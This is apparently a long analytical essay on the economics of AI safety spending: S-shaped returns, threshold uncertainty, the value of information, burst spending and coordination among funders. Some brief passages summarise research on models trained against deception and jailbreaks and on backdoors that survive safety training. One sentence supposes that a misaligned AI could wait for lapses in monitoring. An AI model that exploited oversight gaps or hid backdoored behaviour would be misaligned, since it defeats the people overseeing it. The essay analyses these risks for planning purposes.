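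Global optimisation programs also help, though they can fail too. Moles, Banga and Keller (2004), in *Solving nonconvex climate control problems*, tested several on a model of economic growth and greenhouse gas emissions in which warming can cause abrupt, irreversible damage. Two evolutionary methods, which repeatedly alter a set of candidate solutions and keep the better ones, found the best results. Some simpler random-search methods got close to the best solution faster but then settled on a local optimum, so agreement between several methods is more reassuring than an answer from one.

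Authors should report every peak, with its net gain and the parameter values at which the best choice changes. For the worked example, they would report both peaks and the extinction risk at which the best choice changes, 0.29%. A reader who puts the risk at 0.2% could then see, without solving the model again, that the large budget is not worth its cost.

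## What is known about the shape, and what uncertainty does to it

Nobody has measured how the risk of an AI catastrophe falls as safety spending rises, so the evidence on the shape of the curve is indirect. It comes from fields such as patenting and advertising, from general arguments about research, and from experiments on AI models. Some of it supports an S-shape and some of it doesn't. A planner who doesn't know the true curve can average the possible curves, weighted by how likely each one seems. The average may have diminishing returns even if the true curve has a sharp threshold.

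### Increasing returns in other fields

Bobtcheff and colleagues argue that S-shaped returns are common because small investments often achieve almost nothing. A budget of $100,000, for example, is very unlikely to produce a sophisticated invention. They add that returns must eventually diminish, because otherwise one firm or industry would dominate the economy.

Apart from vaccination, the most relevant case that Bobtcheff and colleagues discuss is research. They report that the probability of getting at least one patent follows a clear S-shape in data from Scherer's *The propensity to patent* (1983), which studied 4,274 lines of business within firms. The probability is very low when a business spends little on research, and it becomes hard to raise further once spending is high.

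Patent counts give a different picture. *Who Does R&D and Who Patents?* found that small firms get far more patents per research dollar than large ones, and that patents per dollar fall with programme size throughout the sample, though it treats this finding as tentative. The two results cover different samples and outcomes, so they need not conflict, but together they do not settle the shape of returns at small budgets. Both also compare different businesses instead of following one business as its budget changes. If patents are easier to get in industries that spend heavily on research, the comparison will exaggerate the effect of spending.

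A curve can look S-shaped when plotted against the logarithm of spending even if returns diminish throughout, so an S-shape on such a chart is not evidence of increasing returns. Jones's exponential curve, for example, has diminishing returns from the first dollar, but on a logarithmic axis it looks S-shaped, with an inflection point at 14.4% of GDP.

### The case for logarithmic returns

A research field usually contains many separate problems, some far harder than others. In *The law of logarithmic returns*, Cotton-Barratt (2015) argued that the total benefit from such a field grows roughly with the logarithm of the resources invested. Each doubling of resources then adds about the same benefit, so returns diminish steeply. The supporting evidence included drug approvals and historical research progress.

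The argument depends on difficulties being spread evenly over several orders of magnitude. For example, a field might have as many problems that cost $1 million to $10 million as problems that cost $10 million to $100 million. It also depends on hard problems being no more valuable on average than easy ones. If researchers solve the easiest problems first, each group of problems then brings the same benefit as the group before but costs about ten times as much.

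Researchers who divide their effort equally among problems still solve the easiest first, even if they don't know in advance which those are. Cotton-Barratt simulated this for 100 equally valuable problems, each 5% harder than the last. Raising total resources from 200 to 1,000 units cut the marginal return to about a quarter, close to the one fifth that exactly logarithmic returns would give.

*Better than logarithmic returns to reasoning*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, objects that this sort of model largely "assumes the conclusion". If some lines of research are orders of magnitude more promising than others, and people pursue the best ones first, returns diminish almost by definition. The model doesn't explain why promise should vary so much.

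The assumption that benefits add up is a more serious problem for AI safety. If each unsolved problem carries its own small chance of catastrophe, solving one removes its share of the risk and the argument works. But if a single unsolved problem is enough to make the programme fail, solving 99 out of 100 achieves very little, and the curve has a threshold near the cost of solving all 100.

Cotton-Barratt also warns that the approximation can fail at the beginning of a field, or when one discovery matters much more than the rest. The marginal test depends most on the approximation at the first dollar of a safety budget, which is spent at the beginning of the field, where the approximation is least reliable.

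### Measurements on AI models

Researchers have recently measured how much effort it takes to reduce particular failures in AI models. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) used AI agents to develop training methods against ten failures, including deception and compliance with jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards). Five agents worked on each failure in parallel, and each method had about 30 minutes of training on one chip. A method's score was the share of the gap it closed between the untreated model's performance and perfect performance.

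For all ten failures, the best score so far rose steadily as the agents tried more methods, and the best methods also worked on a benchmark the agents had never seen. The rise looks more like steady returns than a large threshold, but the best score so far can't fall, and random variation alone makes it rise with more attempts. The scoring rule also affects the shape, because the score is a geometric mean over several benchmarks and stays at zero until a method improves every one of them.

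In another test, training an early version of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 on about 2,400 examples brought its scores on the ten failures close to the released model's. Published training programmes for open models used hundreds or thousands of times as much alignment data. Early effort against known failures can therefore be very productive, though Chen and colleagues caution that the finding does not directly apply to overall alignment.

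In *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws*, Canale (2026) asked how the effort needed to reach a fixed safety target changes with model size. One analysis covered text classifiers, such as spam filters, that attackers try to fool. The computing power needed to cut the attackers' success rate to 10% grew with model size raised to the power 0.60. As a share of the computing power used to train the original model, it fell from about 0.3% for the smallest model to 0.03% for the largest.

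This measures the cost of reaching one point on each model's curve, much as the midpoint m does for a logistic curve. A planner can use it to judge how a threshold might move as models grow, but not whether returns increase before the threshold.

The method mattered as well as the amount of effort. When developers trained the classifiers against a weaker attack, no model of any size reached the target, and attackers' lowest success rate was between 15% and 35%, depending on the task.

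Canale found an even sharper contrast with backdoors, which are hidden behaviours triggered by a particular phrase. When the defender knew the phrase, 128 to 256 training examples were enough to bring the behaviour below the target rate, but when the defender didn't know it, the backdoor survived safety training at four of the five model sizes. A programme could face a similar threshold if most of its training effort achieves little until it discovers what to look for.

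These failure rates don't measure the risk of catastrophe, because they cover failures that researchers already know how to test for, and a catastrophe might come from one that nobody has tested for. Canale shows in a simple model that measured alignment can stay at 100% while true alignment falls, because the tests miss a category of failure that grows faster than the others.

Even a perfect measurement of the failure rate would not determine the shape of the catastrophe curve. In Ebel and Mitra's model, for example, defence has diminishing returns against a single attempt but not against an attacker who can keep trying. Safety spending can therefore have diminishing returns on a benchmark but increasing returns in reducing catastrophe risk.

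Economic modellers fill this gap with judgment. Gan fits the productivity of safety research to two figures from the AI Futures Project: a 75% chance of catastrophe at full speed, and about 40% if governments cap the risk that outside assessors estimate for each company. With two figures, a modeller can set the height of a curve whose form is already chosen, but can't test whether that form is right.

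### A threshold at an unknown level

Suppose the true safety curve is a step, so that spending D or more removes all the removable risk and spending less removes none. The planner doesn't know D but can give the probability F(x) that D is at most x. Cotton-Barratt used this set-up for research problems of unknown difficulty.

A budget of x removes all the removable risk with probability F(x) and none of it with probability 1 − F(x). The expected fraction removed is therefore

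G(x) = 1·F(x) + 0·(1 − F(x)) = F(x)

and the expected net gain over spending nothing is

N(x) = B·F(x) − x/(1 − x)

The marginal benefit is B·f(x), where f, the slope of F, is the probability density of the threshold. An extra dollar is therefore worth B times the chance that it takes the budget over the threshold. If the density falls throughout, each dollar is less likely than the last to do this, so returns diminish from the first dollar. If the density rises and then falls, the expected benefit curve is S-shaped, with its inflection point at the most likely value of the threshold.

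Bobtcheff and colleagues apply the same reasoning to hospitals preparing for a crisis. The chance that a given number of emergency units is enough is the chance that demand doesn't exceed that number, so the benefit curve is the cumulative distribution of demand.

If the planner's belief about the threshold D is exponential with a mean of 14.4% of GDP, then F(x) = 1 − exp(−x/0.144) = 1 − exp(−6.93x), which is exactly Jones's G(x). The median threshold is 10% of GDP. A planner with this belief is certain that the effects of safety spending are all-or-nothing, but should still follow the ordinary first-order condition and spend 15.8% of GDP. That budget has a 67% chance of clearing the threshold and a 33% chance of achieving nothing.

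The logistic curve from the worked example, with k = 60, corresponds to a much narrower belief: the planner expects the threshold to be about 10% of GDP, with a standard deviation of 3 percentage points. Because the planner thinks the threshold is very unlikely to be near zero, the first dollar is almost worthless. If the planner instead thought every threshold from zero to 20% of GDP was equally likely, returns would be constant up to 20%.

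### How wide the uncertainty has to be

A lognormal belief is a natural choice for someone unsure of a threshold's order of magnitude. The logarithm of D then follows a bell curve, whose standard deviation s measures the uncertainty. If the median of D is M, the density peaks at M·exp(−s²), so the inflection point moves towards zero very quickly as s grows.

The table uses a median of 10% of GDP and Jones's baseline value of B, 0.61. The second column gives the range that has about a two-thirds chance of containing D. The fourth gives the trough in the net gain.

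| Standard deviation of log D | Two-thirds range for D | Inflection point | Trough | Best budget | Net gain at best budget | Marginal benefit at 0.1% of GDP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 7.8% to 12.8% | 9.4% | 5.6% | 15.4% | 0.402 | almost 0 |
| 0.5 | 6.1% to 16.5% | 7.8% | 3.1% | 17.6% | 0.318 | almost 0 |
| 1 | 3.7% to 27% | 3.7% | 0.70% | 15.7% | 0.225 | 0.006 |
| 2 | 1.4% to 74% | 0.18% | 0.003% | 9.9% | 0.194 | 8.6 |

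In the last row, the curve is still S-shaped and the first dollar is still worthless. But the trough is at 0.003% of GDP, or less than $3 per person a year at the US income level Jones uses. A planner who already spends more than that can safely use the marginal test. At 0.1% of GDP, the next dollar returns more than eight dollars' worth of safety, and further increases lead to the best budget.

The marginal test works only if the uncertainty is wide enough to give budgets near the present one a real chance of success, and a standard deviation of 1 isn't wide enough. It already allows a threshold anywhere from 4% to 27% of GDP, which most people would call very uncertain, yet a planner spending 0.1% of GDP would get back less than one cent on the next dollar.

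Cotton-Barratt describes a stronger kind of ignorance, in which no tenfold range of difficulties has more than about a 30% chance of containing the true difficulty. For a lognormal belief, that requires a standard deviation of about 3 in the natural log of difficulty. If the median difficulty is 10% of GDP, the inflection point is at about 0.001% of GDP.

Cotton-Barratt's own simple model is a log-uniform belief, which gives every doubling of resources the same chance of success between a lowest plausible difficulty a and a highest b:

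F(x) = ln(x/a)/ln(b/a)

If the threshold could be anywhere from 0.1% to 100% of GDP, each doubling of spending within that range adds 10 percentage points to the chance of success, and the best budget is 7.5% of GDP. Returns diminish throughout the range, but spending less than 0.1% of GDP still achieves nothing.

Uncertainty can also reverse the recommendation when the threshold is likely to be high. Suppose the median threshold is 30% of GDP. A planner who knew the threshold was exactly 30% would spend 30%, for a net gain of 0.181. If the standard deviation is 0.25 or 1, the best budget is zero, because reaching the threshold with reasonable confidence would cost too much. With a standard deviation of 2, the best budget is 8.3% of GDP. That budget has only a 26% chance of working, but the net gain is 0.068 because wide uncertainty makes low thresholds more likely.

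A small doubt doesn't have the same effect. Suppose a planner is nearly sure that the threshold is far above zero but gives some weight to the exponential belief behind Jones's curve. The first dollar is worth spending only if that weight exceeds 24%.

### Expected values and honest beliefs

A planner who maximises expected utility, as Jones's does, can replace the true curve with F(x), because only the expected risk matters to them. If a planner instead wants a guarantee, and knows only that the threshold lies between 1% and 30% of GDP, the choice is again between zero and 30%, because any budget below 30% might achieve nothing. With B at 0.61, spending 30% is worth the cost. If the threshold could be as high as 50%, the guarantee would cost more than it was worth and the planner would spend nothing.

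The argument also has to use a belief the planner actually holds, not one chosen to make the calculation easy. For example, the exponential belief and the lognormal belief with a standard deviation of 1 have the same median and nearly the same best budgets (15.8% and 15.7% of GDP) and net gains (0.218 and 0.225). But at a budget of 0.1% of GDP, the marginal benefit is 4.2 under the exponential belief and 0.006 under the lognormal.

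The results differ because the two beliefs put different probabilities on very low thresholds. The chance that 1% of GDP is enough is 6.7% under the exponential and 1.1% under the lognormal. Few people could say confidently which figure is closer to their own view, and there is little evidence to help them choose. The choice affects the whole-budget test far less, since a large budget is much better than none under either belief.

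A planner can check an exponential belief by asking whether they would accept odds of 14 to 1 against 1% of GDP being enough. Someone who thinks any serious programme needs 2% of GDP just for preparation should refuse, because they give thresholds below 2% no probability. Cotton-Barratt makes a similar point about tasks that combine an unpredictable part with a long, predictable one. The total is uncertain, but it can't be less than the predictable part.

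The planner should also allow for the chance that no budget will work. If that chance is 30%, F(x) is 30% lower at every budget. On Jones's curve, the best budget then falls from 15.8% to 12.0% of GDP, but returns still diminish from the first dollar.

### Learning where the threshold is

Better information about the threshold can be very valuable. Under the exponential belief, a planner who could learn the threshold D before choosing a budget would spend exactly D if it were below 38% of GDP, and nothing otherwise. The expected net gain would rise from 0.218 to 0.432, because the planner would never spend more than the threshold or fund a programme that was going to fall short.

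Radner and Stiglitz proved in 1984 that, under certain conditions, the marginal value of information is zero for someone who starts with none. *Another Look at the Radner-Stiglitz Nonconcavity in the Value of Information* (Chade and Schlee, 2001) explains the conditions and extends the result. Roughly, the evidence must become more informative gradually, and a slight change in belief must not cause a sudden change in the best decision.

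Whitmeyer (2024) explains in *Call the Dentist! A (Con-)Cavity in the Value of Information* that the reason is simplest when there are only a few possible actions, each of which is best for a range of beliefs. Evidence that moves a belief only slightly within its range doesn't change the decision, so it has no value to the decision-maker.

The safety budget from the worked example shows how this happens. Suppose the extinction risk is 0.1% with 90% probability and 1.1% with 10% probability. The average is 0.2%, below the switching point of 0.29%, so the planner spends nothing. A study could show which risk is correct, but it may be wrong. If it indicates the higher risk and the planner believes it enough, they spend 12.9% of GDP.

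| Chance that the study is right | Average risk after a "high risk" result | Expected gain from the study |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.20% | 0 |
| 60% | 0.24% | 0 |
| 70% | 0.31% | 0.004 |
| 80% | 0.41% | 0.016 |
| 90% | 0.60% | 0.029 |
| 100% | 1.10% | 0.042 |

A study that is right 60% of the time contains information, but even a "high risk" result leaves the average risk below the switching point. Such a study has no value unless its accuracy exceeds 67%. A planner who judged research by the value of the first small improvement in accuracy would commission none, even though a perfect study would be worth 0.042.

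Chade and Schlee note that people in this situation buy either a substantial amount of information or none, and that demand jumps when the price falls far enough. So a budget for studying AI risk can be all-or-nothing for the same mathematical reason as a safety budget.

The result has exceptions. A planner exactly at the switching point can benefit from even the slightest evidence, because it breaks a tie. A little information can also be valuable if it comes as a small chance of a conclusive answer. In the example, a study that has a 5% chance of revealing the true risk and otherwise reveals nothing is worth 5% of 0.042. The value rises in proportion to that chance, with no threshold.

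Whitmeyer shows that the returns to information depend heavily on how its quantity is measured. Suppose it is measured by how far the evidence is expected to move beliefs. If the planner always gets the most useful evidence of a given quantity, information has diminishing returns and even a small amount is worth something. If the planner gets the least useful evidence, a small amount is almost always worthless. A small research budget should therefore go first to tests that could occasionally change the decision, ahead of tests that reliably shift beliefs slightly.

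Nobody can observe an averted catastrophe, so we can learn about D by trying out the safety programme only if evaluators have some other evidence of how much risk remains.

Waiting for better information also leaves people exposed in the meantime, and the gain from waiting may be small. In *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, Gan compared constant splits of computing power that a regulator chooses before and after learning how safety research works. Choosing early was only slightly worse in the cases tested, unless safety work also made AI more capable. But Gan's baseline assumes diminishing returns to safety computing power. A planner who faces a threshold could lose much more by committing early to a budget that turns out to be just below it.

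## Spending over time: saving, bursts and accumulated knowledge

So far the planner has chosen one budget and spent it evenly over the whole period. A planner who can vary spending from year to year could, for example, spend heavily for a few years or save now to spend more later. Whether this helps depends on how spending reduces the hazard (in this section, mostly a rate per month or year). Monitoring AI systems for signs of attack protects people only while someone pays for it, so the hazard depends on current spending, a flow. Research into safer systems leaves knowledge that still protects people after the spending stops, so the hazard depends on accumulated knowledge, a stock.

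### Alternating between zero and a large budget

Suppose the worked example's safety curve applies year by year, so that each year's spending determines how much of that year's removable hazard remains. A society that can afford an average of only 4% of GDP could spend 4% every year and remove 2.4% of the removable hazard. With the same average budget, it could instead spend 13.25% of GDP for 30% of the time and nothing for the rest. This would remove 87.5% of the removable hazard in the years with spending, or 26% averaged over all years.

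The best spending level for the active years is the one that removes the most risk per dollar, which here is 13.25% of GDP. This is slightly above the earlier figure of 12.9%, which minimized average cost measured in lost consumption instead of dollars. Alternating between active and inactive years replaces the flat early part of the S-curve with a straight line, along which each 1% of GDP in average spending removes 6.6% of the removable risk.

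| Average budget, share of GDP | Share of time at 13.25% | Removable risk removed, even spending | Removable risk removed, alternating |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 15% | 0.6% | 13% |
| 4% | 30% | 2.4% | 26% |
| 8% | 60% | 23% | 53% |
| 12% | 91% | 77% | 79% |

With the worked example's stakes, spending 4% of GDP every year produces a net loss of 0.027, while alternating produces a net gain of 0.115. That is still far below the 0.405 from spending 15.3% every year. Alternating therefore helps most when the planner cannot spend the larger amount every year.

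Spending in bursts can also remove the jump in the best budget. If society saves during the idle years to keep consumption the same every year, and we ignore interest, the loss from lower consumption is x/(1 − x) for an average budget of x. The first-order condition along the straight line is then 6.6·B = 1/(1 − x)². Marginal benefit is constant and marginal cost rises, so there is no trough. The best average budget rises smoothly from zero at an extinction risk of 0.25% to 13.25% of GDP at 0.33%. At the old switching point of 0.286%, it is about 6.9%, which means running the full programme about half the time.

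### What advertisers learned about bursts

Marketing researchers have studied this kind of spending, which they call pulsing, for decades. In *Optimal Advertising Expenditure* (1971), Sasieni showed that when advertising has increasing returns, a firm can always do better by switching rapidly between two levels of spending. His example of a firm that needs this policy is one in a small market with low profit margins. Advertising below a certain threshold achieves nothing, and the firm can't profitably stay above it.

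Feinberg (1992), in *Pulsing Policies for Aggregate Advertising Models*, explained the result with the same tangent line. If the best long-run level of spending is below the tangency point, the firm should alternate between spending nothing and spending at the tangency point. If it is above, the firm should spend steadily. A problem with these models is that switching infinitely fast is best. Sasieni (1989), in *Optimal Advertising Strategies*, found that the average response to pulsing falls as the cycle gets longer, so any cycle a firm can follow is worse than a slightly shorter one.

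Feinberg's solution was to have consumers respond only to a smoothed average of recent spending. Very rapid switching then has the same effect as steady spending at that average, which achieves little if the average is on the flat part of the S-curve. Slower bursts still make the average rise and fall, and can be best. Without such smoothing, regular cycles are hard to justify. In *On Continuous-Time Optimal Advertising Under S-Shaped Response* (Feinberg, 2001), he studied a broad class of models in which the change in sales depends only on current sales and current advertising, and found that continuous cycles are never optimal, contrary to earlier findings from models that divide time into discrete periods.

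The evidence for the S-shape was also thin. *Advertising Pulsing Policies for Generating Awareness for New Products* (Mahajan and Muller, 1986) compared how pulsed and even spending affect awareness. In *Comments*, Little (1986) replied that this analysis assumed an S-shaped response, and that researchers still needed to find out to what extent such responses exist. According to Feinberg's 1992 review, field evidence had often favoured even spending, though not conclusively.

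### Why bursts suit AI safety badly

A society that stops paying for protection against catastrophe faces the full hazard until it starts again, and may not get another chance, whereas an advertiser who stops for a month can win back the lost sales. The 26% in the example already accounts for this, but only if a catastrophe is equally likely at any time.

That assumption is doubtful. If attackers can see when protection lapses, they can wait for an idle year, and a misaligned AI system capable of planning might do the same. Alternating would then remove almost no risk. If the danger comes at one foreseeable date, such as the release of a particular system, the planner should save the money for that date instead of spending it in a regular cycle.

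Gan's *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, for example, describes a scenario in which three quarters of the danger falls in the last three months of an 18-month period of rapid AI progress. A budget that could protect people for 30% of that period would last 5.4 months. Spending it all over the last 5.4 months would cover more than three quarters of the danger, while spending it in a regular cycle would cover about 30% on average.

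Safety teams also take time to form. Suppose every burst needs a year of full spending before it reduces any risk, and the society in the example can afford three active years in ten. Three one-year bursts would reduce no risk, while a single three-year burst would give two years of protection and remove 17.5% of the removable risk. Start-up costs therefore favour a few long bursts, unlike the simple advertising models, which favour many short ones.

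### When knowledge accumulates

Research spending can build up towards a threshold over many years. Suppose that spending a total of one year's GDP, at any pace, buys enough knowledge to remove all the removable risk, and that spending less removes none. A society that spends 10% of GDP a year finishes in ten years, and one that spends 4% finishes in 25. The smaller budget still reaches the threshold, though possibly too late, whereas on the worked example's curve it is nearly useless.

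With a known deadline ten years away, the annual budget has a threshold at 10% of GDP. An uncertain deadline smooths the threshold into an S-curve. If the danger arrives at a constant rate of 5% a year, the chance that the knowledge is ready in time is

exp(−0.05/x)

where x is the annual budget as a share of GDP.

| Annual budget, x | Years needed | Chance of finishing in time |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 100 | 0.7% |
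| 2% | 50 | 8% |
| 4% | 25 | 29% |
| 10% | 10 | 61% |
| 20% | 5 | 78% |

Marginal returns to annual spending rise until spending reaches 2.5% of GDP, then fall. Halving the arrival rate would lower this inflection point to 1.25% of GDP, because a slow programme would have more time. So accumulation makes small budgets more useful if the deadline is likely to be distant, but it doesn't make the first dollar worth spending.

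Knowledge can also go out of date. If a fixed fraction of the stock becomes obsolete each year, a constant budget builds the stock only to the level where new knowledge replaces what is lost. At a loss rate of 3% a year, a society that spends less than 3% of GDP never reaches the threshold. At much higher loss rates, the stock depends mainly on recent spending, and the problem resembles the flow case.

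### A threshold set by a promise

Gan's *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* examines whether a regulator can promise both to cap the monthly hazard and to limit the delay to AI progress. The scenario caps the hazard at 0.0492 per month, which means about a 4.8% chance of catastrophe over a month at the cap. Without safety knowledge, operating the final AI model would alone create a hazard of 2.82 per month. Safety research therefore has to cut that hazard 57-fold, which takes about 5.8 halvings.

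In Gan's model, each unit of knowledge reduces all later hazard by the same proportion, so every halving takes the same amount of learning. If the lab puts all its computing power into safety research, one halving takes 2.9 months and the whole cut takes at least 17.2 months. The regulator can allow 30 months, which is 18 months at full speed plus a 12-month delay representing the time a rival would need to catch up.

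The figure of 17.2 months is based on the assumption that safety research is as productive as the scenario's judgments imply. Gan shows that if its productivity is less than 57% of that level, both promises can't be kept, however computing power is divided. Even above 57%, success isn't certain, because the calculation leaves no computing power for developing AI.

Gan therefore also constructs a plan that works, in which the lab spends 12 months on safety research alone and then develops AI along its original path, a year late. The supply of computing power has quadrupled by then, so the original research takes 12.5% of the lab's computing power instead of 50%, and the rest can go to safety. The plan needs productivity of at least 69% of the scenario's level. At that level, it leaves an 8% chance of catastrophe, compared with 75% in the scenario's full-speed case. However, customers get no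 computing power until month 30, and over five years they lose 13% of the value of the lab's services.

The all-or-nothing element comes from the promise to keep the hazard below the cap. The safety curve has no such threshold. At half the scenario's productivity, 30 months of learning at the maximum rate would cut the hazard about 34-fold, or by 97%, but the regulator would still break the promise. Giving up on safety research because it couldn't reach the cap would be a serious mistake.

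### Early bursts without increasing returns

When safety knowledge accumulates, planners have a reason to concentrate spending even without an S-curve, because knowledge gained early protects people for longer. An example is the customer-funded rule from *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* that lowers the probability of catastrophe to 51%. Gan compared it with simpler schedules that took the same amount of services from customers.

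| Schedule for safety's share of computing power | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|
| 5% throughout (no extra safety research) | 75.0% |
| 14.8% throughout | 57.7% |
| 25.8% at first, then 5% | 52.1% |
| Twelve stages, starting above one third and falling to 5% | 51.0% |

Most of the gain from better timing comes from a single early burst. Customers also lose less when a given share of computing power goes to safety research early, because computing power is scarcer and AI models are weaker then. Returns to safety computing power always diminish in this model, so a lab that cuts its safety share sharply after an early burst isn't necessarily responding to increasing returns.

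Doing safety research later could be better if stronger AI models made it much more productive. Gan finds that safety's share could grow relative to customers' share only if this productivity rose more than 3.16-fold over the period. The case for an early burst also depends on the assumptions that the danger ends with the period and that safety learning depends on the share of computing power, not the amount.

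*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* tests the same question with a 12-month pause in AI development, during which the lab moves its capability research into safety. Starting the pause immediately lowers the probability of catastrophe from 75% to 15%. Waiting helps noticeably only if safety research becomes three times as productive and half of early knowledge stops being useful for later models. In that case, the best time to start is month 9.2, but waiting until then only lowers the probability of catastrophe from 30% to 27%.

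### Saving to reach the steep part

A funder who can't yet afford an effective programme may do best to spend nothing now, save, and spend everything later. Suppose that a programme costs $10 billion and spending any less achieves nothing. A funder with $4 billion, earning 8.5% a year, can pay for it after about 11 years. If the danger arrives at a rate of 5% a year, there is a 57% chance that the funder can pay for the programme before then.

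The fullest model of this choice with an S-shaped success function comes from Cook and Corlouer (2022), in *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work*. AGI is artificial general intelligence, which would match people across a wide range of tasks. A single funder divides money each year between research, influence over AI developers, and saving. Research and influence accumulate and together determine preparedness, S. If AGI arrives in year t, the probability of a good outcome is

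Q(t) = 1/(1 + exp(−l·(S(t) − S₀)))

where S₀ is the level of preparedness that gives an even chance and l is the steepness. (The technical appendix leaves out the reciprocal, which is evidently a slip, since the simplified version of the model includes it.) The funder doesn't know when AGI will arrive, so the objective averages over possible dates:

U = ∫ Q(t)·p(t)·exp(−dt) dt

Here p(t) is the probability density of arrival at time t, and d is a discount rate that allows for other catastrophes.

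Because returns follow an S-curve, the best spending schedule depends on the size of the fund. A large funder should spend quickly to reach the steep part of the curve, while a smaller one should save so that it can get there later. Cook and Corlouer illustrate this with funds of $40 billion and $400 million. But a funder that can't reach the steep part this century, however much it spends, should spend at a steadier rate.

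The best rate of spending also depends on when AGI is expected. When safety is hard and the median arrival date for AGI is 2030, the best schedule spends an average of about 35% of the fund each year in the 2020s. With a median of 2040, it spends about 8%. Saving is rarely best for a funder who expects AGI soon. For it to be best, the chance of success now must be low, the funder must be able to reach the steep part of the curve within a few decades, and the discount rate must be low, among other things.

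Even a poor funder in this model keeps spending something. A year's research output grows with spending raised to the power 0.3, and influence with spending raised to the power 0.2. Like the square root in Gan's model, both functions make the first dollar each year worth something. They also make bursts inefficient, since doubling research spending in a year raises output that year by only 23%.

These features may explain a pattern in Cook and Corlouer's results. The table shows their values of U, the discounted probability of success, for funds of different sizes. The last column, calculated from their figures, gives the average gain in U for each $100 million added since the row above.

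| Starting fund | Discounted probability of success | Gain per extra $100 million, percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| $4 million | 3.1% | n/a |
| $40 million | 4.4% | 3.6 |
| $400 million | 9.2% | 1.3 |
| $2 billion | 21.9% | 0.79 |
| $4 billion | 31.7% | 0.49 |
| $40 billion | 66.8% | 0.10 |

Success is S-shaped in preparedness, but the returns to money diminish from each row to the next, so an S-curve in a model doesn't guarantee an all-or-nothing budget. Uncertainty about the arrival date, diminishing returns within each year and the freedom to choose when to spend probably all help smooth the curve. Returns could still increase between the listed sizes or with other inputs.

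Cook and Corlouer conclude that funders should spend at least 5% of their capital each year, up from at most 3% at the time. That figure depends on guesses for the model's inputs, of which there are around 40. Cook reports spending at least five minutes on each estimate, "sometimes no more". The inputs also date from October 2022, a month before the crypto exchange FTX collapsed. FTX's founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, accounted for more than half of the $32.3 billion that Cook and Corlouer estimated was available to the wider effective altruism community.

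Cook and Corlouer find spending schedules by solving first-order conditions extended to choices over time, so their program can stop at a local optimum. They use additional methods to prevent this but warn that the program doesn't always find the best schedule.

### When the starting point matters

In the worked example, a planner who compares complete budgets chooses to spend 15.3% of GDP, whatever the starting point. But when knowledge accumulates, the starting point can affect the planner's choice, even if the planner compares every possible plan.

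Suppose again that all the knowledge needed costs a total of one year's GDP, but that society now has only ten years to buy it. The extinction risk is 1%, half of it removable, and costs count over all ten years, so the benefit B is 0.061. A society that starts with no knowledge has to spend 10% of GDP a year. That costs 0.111 in lost consumption, more than the benefit, so it should spend nothing. A society that already has 60% of the knowledge needs to spend only 4% of GDP a year, at a cost of 0.042, so it should buy the rest. Spending is worthwhile only for a society that starts with more than 42.5% of the required knowledge.

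Skiba (1978) found a threshold of this kind in a model of economic growth in which returns to capital first increase and then diminish, and Dechert and Nishimura (1983) analysed the conditions for it in more detail. The best plan is to run capital down if the stock is below the threshold and to keep building it if the stock is above. At the threshold, the two plans are equally good, although they lead to very different futures.

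Such a threshold depends on the planner's patience and the size of the benefit. At an extinction risk of 2%, B doubles to 0.122, and even the society with no knowledge should start spending. Two governments that agree about the risk and the technology can still reasonably choose opposite budgets if one has inherited a mature research programme and the other hasn't.

### Zero spending in a growing economy

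A safety budget can also stay at zero for a long time and then rise quickly when returns always diminish. Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, model a planner in an economy where technology makes people richer but also more likely to destroy themselves. Each year, the planner decides what share x of potential consumption people may enjoy and gives up the rest for safety. The hazard rate is

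δ = δ̄·A^α·x^β

where A is the level of technology and δ̄ sets the overall scale. Because β is greater than one, each further sacrifice removes less hazard than the one before.

The best policy is nevertheless to sacrifice no consumption until a date t*. The first sacrifice removes only a finite amount of hazard, and people are initially too poor for that to be worthwhile. As they get richer, extra consumption matters less to them and the future becomes more valuable, so the first sacrifice eventually becomes worthwhile. This is the ordinary corner solution from Jones's model, and growth gradually moves the planner out of it.

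In the paper's simulation, the present is year 75, and safety spending begins only around year 100. Trammell and Aschenbrenner chose some of the parameters to make the illustration clear, so this timing isn't a forecast. They call the long period of zero spending potentially unappealing and attribute it to the shape of the hazard function near zero spending. If the first unit of safety spending were infinitely productive, the planner would spend something from the start, even while the hazard was still rising.

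Once safety spending begins at t* in the simulation, the share of potential consumption that people keep falls by at least 1.2% a year. Ten years later, safety spending therefore exceeds 11% of potential consumption, having risen continuously from zero. If the flow of safety benefits were sufficiently S-shaped, and people could not save or alternate between low and high spending, spending would jump from zero instead.

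## Several payers, subsidies and minimum budgets

Many governments, companies and foundations pay for AI safety, and each receives only part of the benefit, whereas a single planner would pay for everything and receive all the benefit. A worthwhile programme may therefore go unfunded even if every payer compares complete budgets correctly. Governments can respond with subsidies, grants or legal minimums, and how well these work also depends on the shape of the safety curve.

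### A threshold shared by several funders

Suppose a safety programme costs $10 billion and achieves nothing on a smaller budget. Five funders would each gain $4 billion from it, so the total benefit is twice the cost, but none of them would pay for it alone. If the other four pay nothing, $2 billion from the fifth is wasted. If they pay $2 billion each, the fifth funder's $2 billion completes the programme and brings that funder a gain of $4 billion. It is therefore stable for all five to pay $2 billion and also stable for none to pay, because in either case no funder can do better by changing only its own contribution.

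Each funder's choice depends on what it expects the others to do. Paying $2 billion for a chance of gaining $4 billion makes sense only if the others are more likely than not to pay. Five funders who agree about the costs and benefits may still all pay nothing because each doubts that the others will contribute.

The smoother curve from the worked example adds a second problem. Suppose the world is divided into countries of equal size, their total spending determines the risk, and each country counts only the benefit to its own people. The table shows the stable outcomes at a 1% extinction risk.

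| Number of countries | Stable budgets, share of each country's GDP | Removable risk removed at the positive budget |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15.3% | 96% |
| 2 | 14.1% | 92% |
| 3 | 0% or 13.3% | 88% |
| 5 | 0% or 12.0% | 77% |
| 7 | 0% or 10.7% | 60% |
| 8 or more | 0% | n/a |

With two countries, either would fund a large programme alone if the other paid nothing. With three to seven, none would act alone, but joint spending is stable once it exists. With eight, even the most productive dollar, at the midpoint, brings the country that spends it only 1.15 in benefits, less than the marginal cost of 1.23, although it brings the world 9.17.

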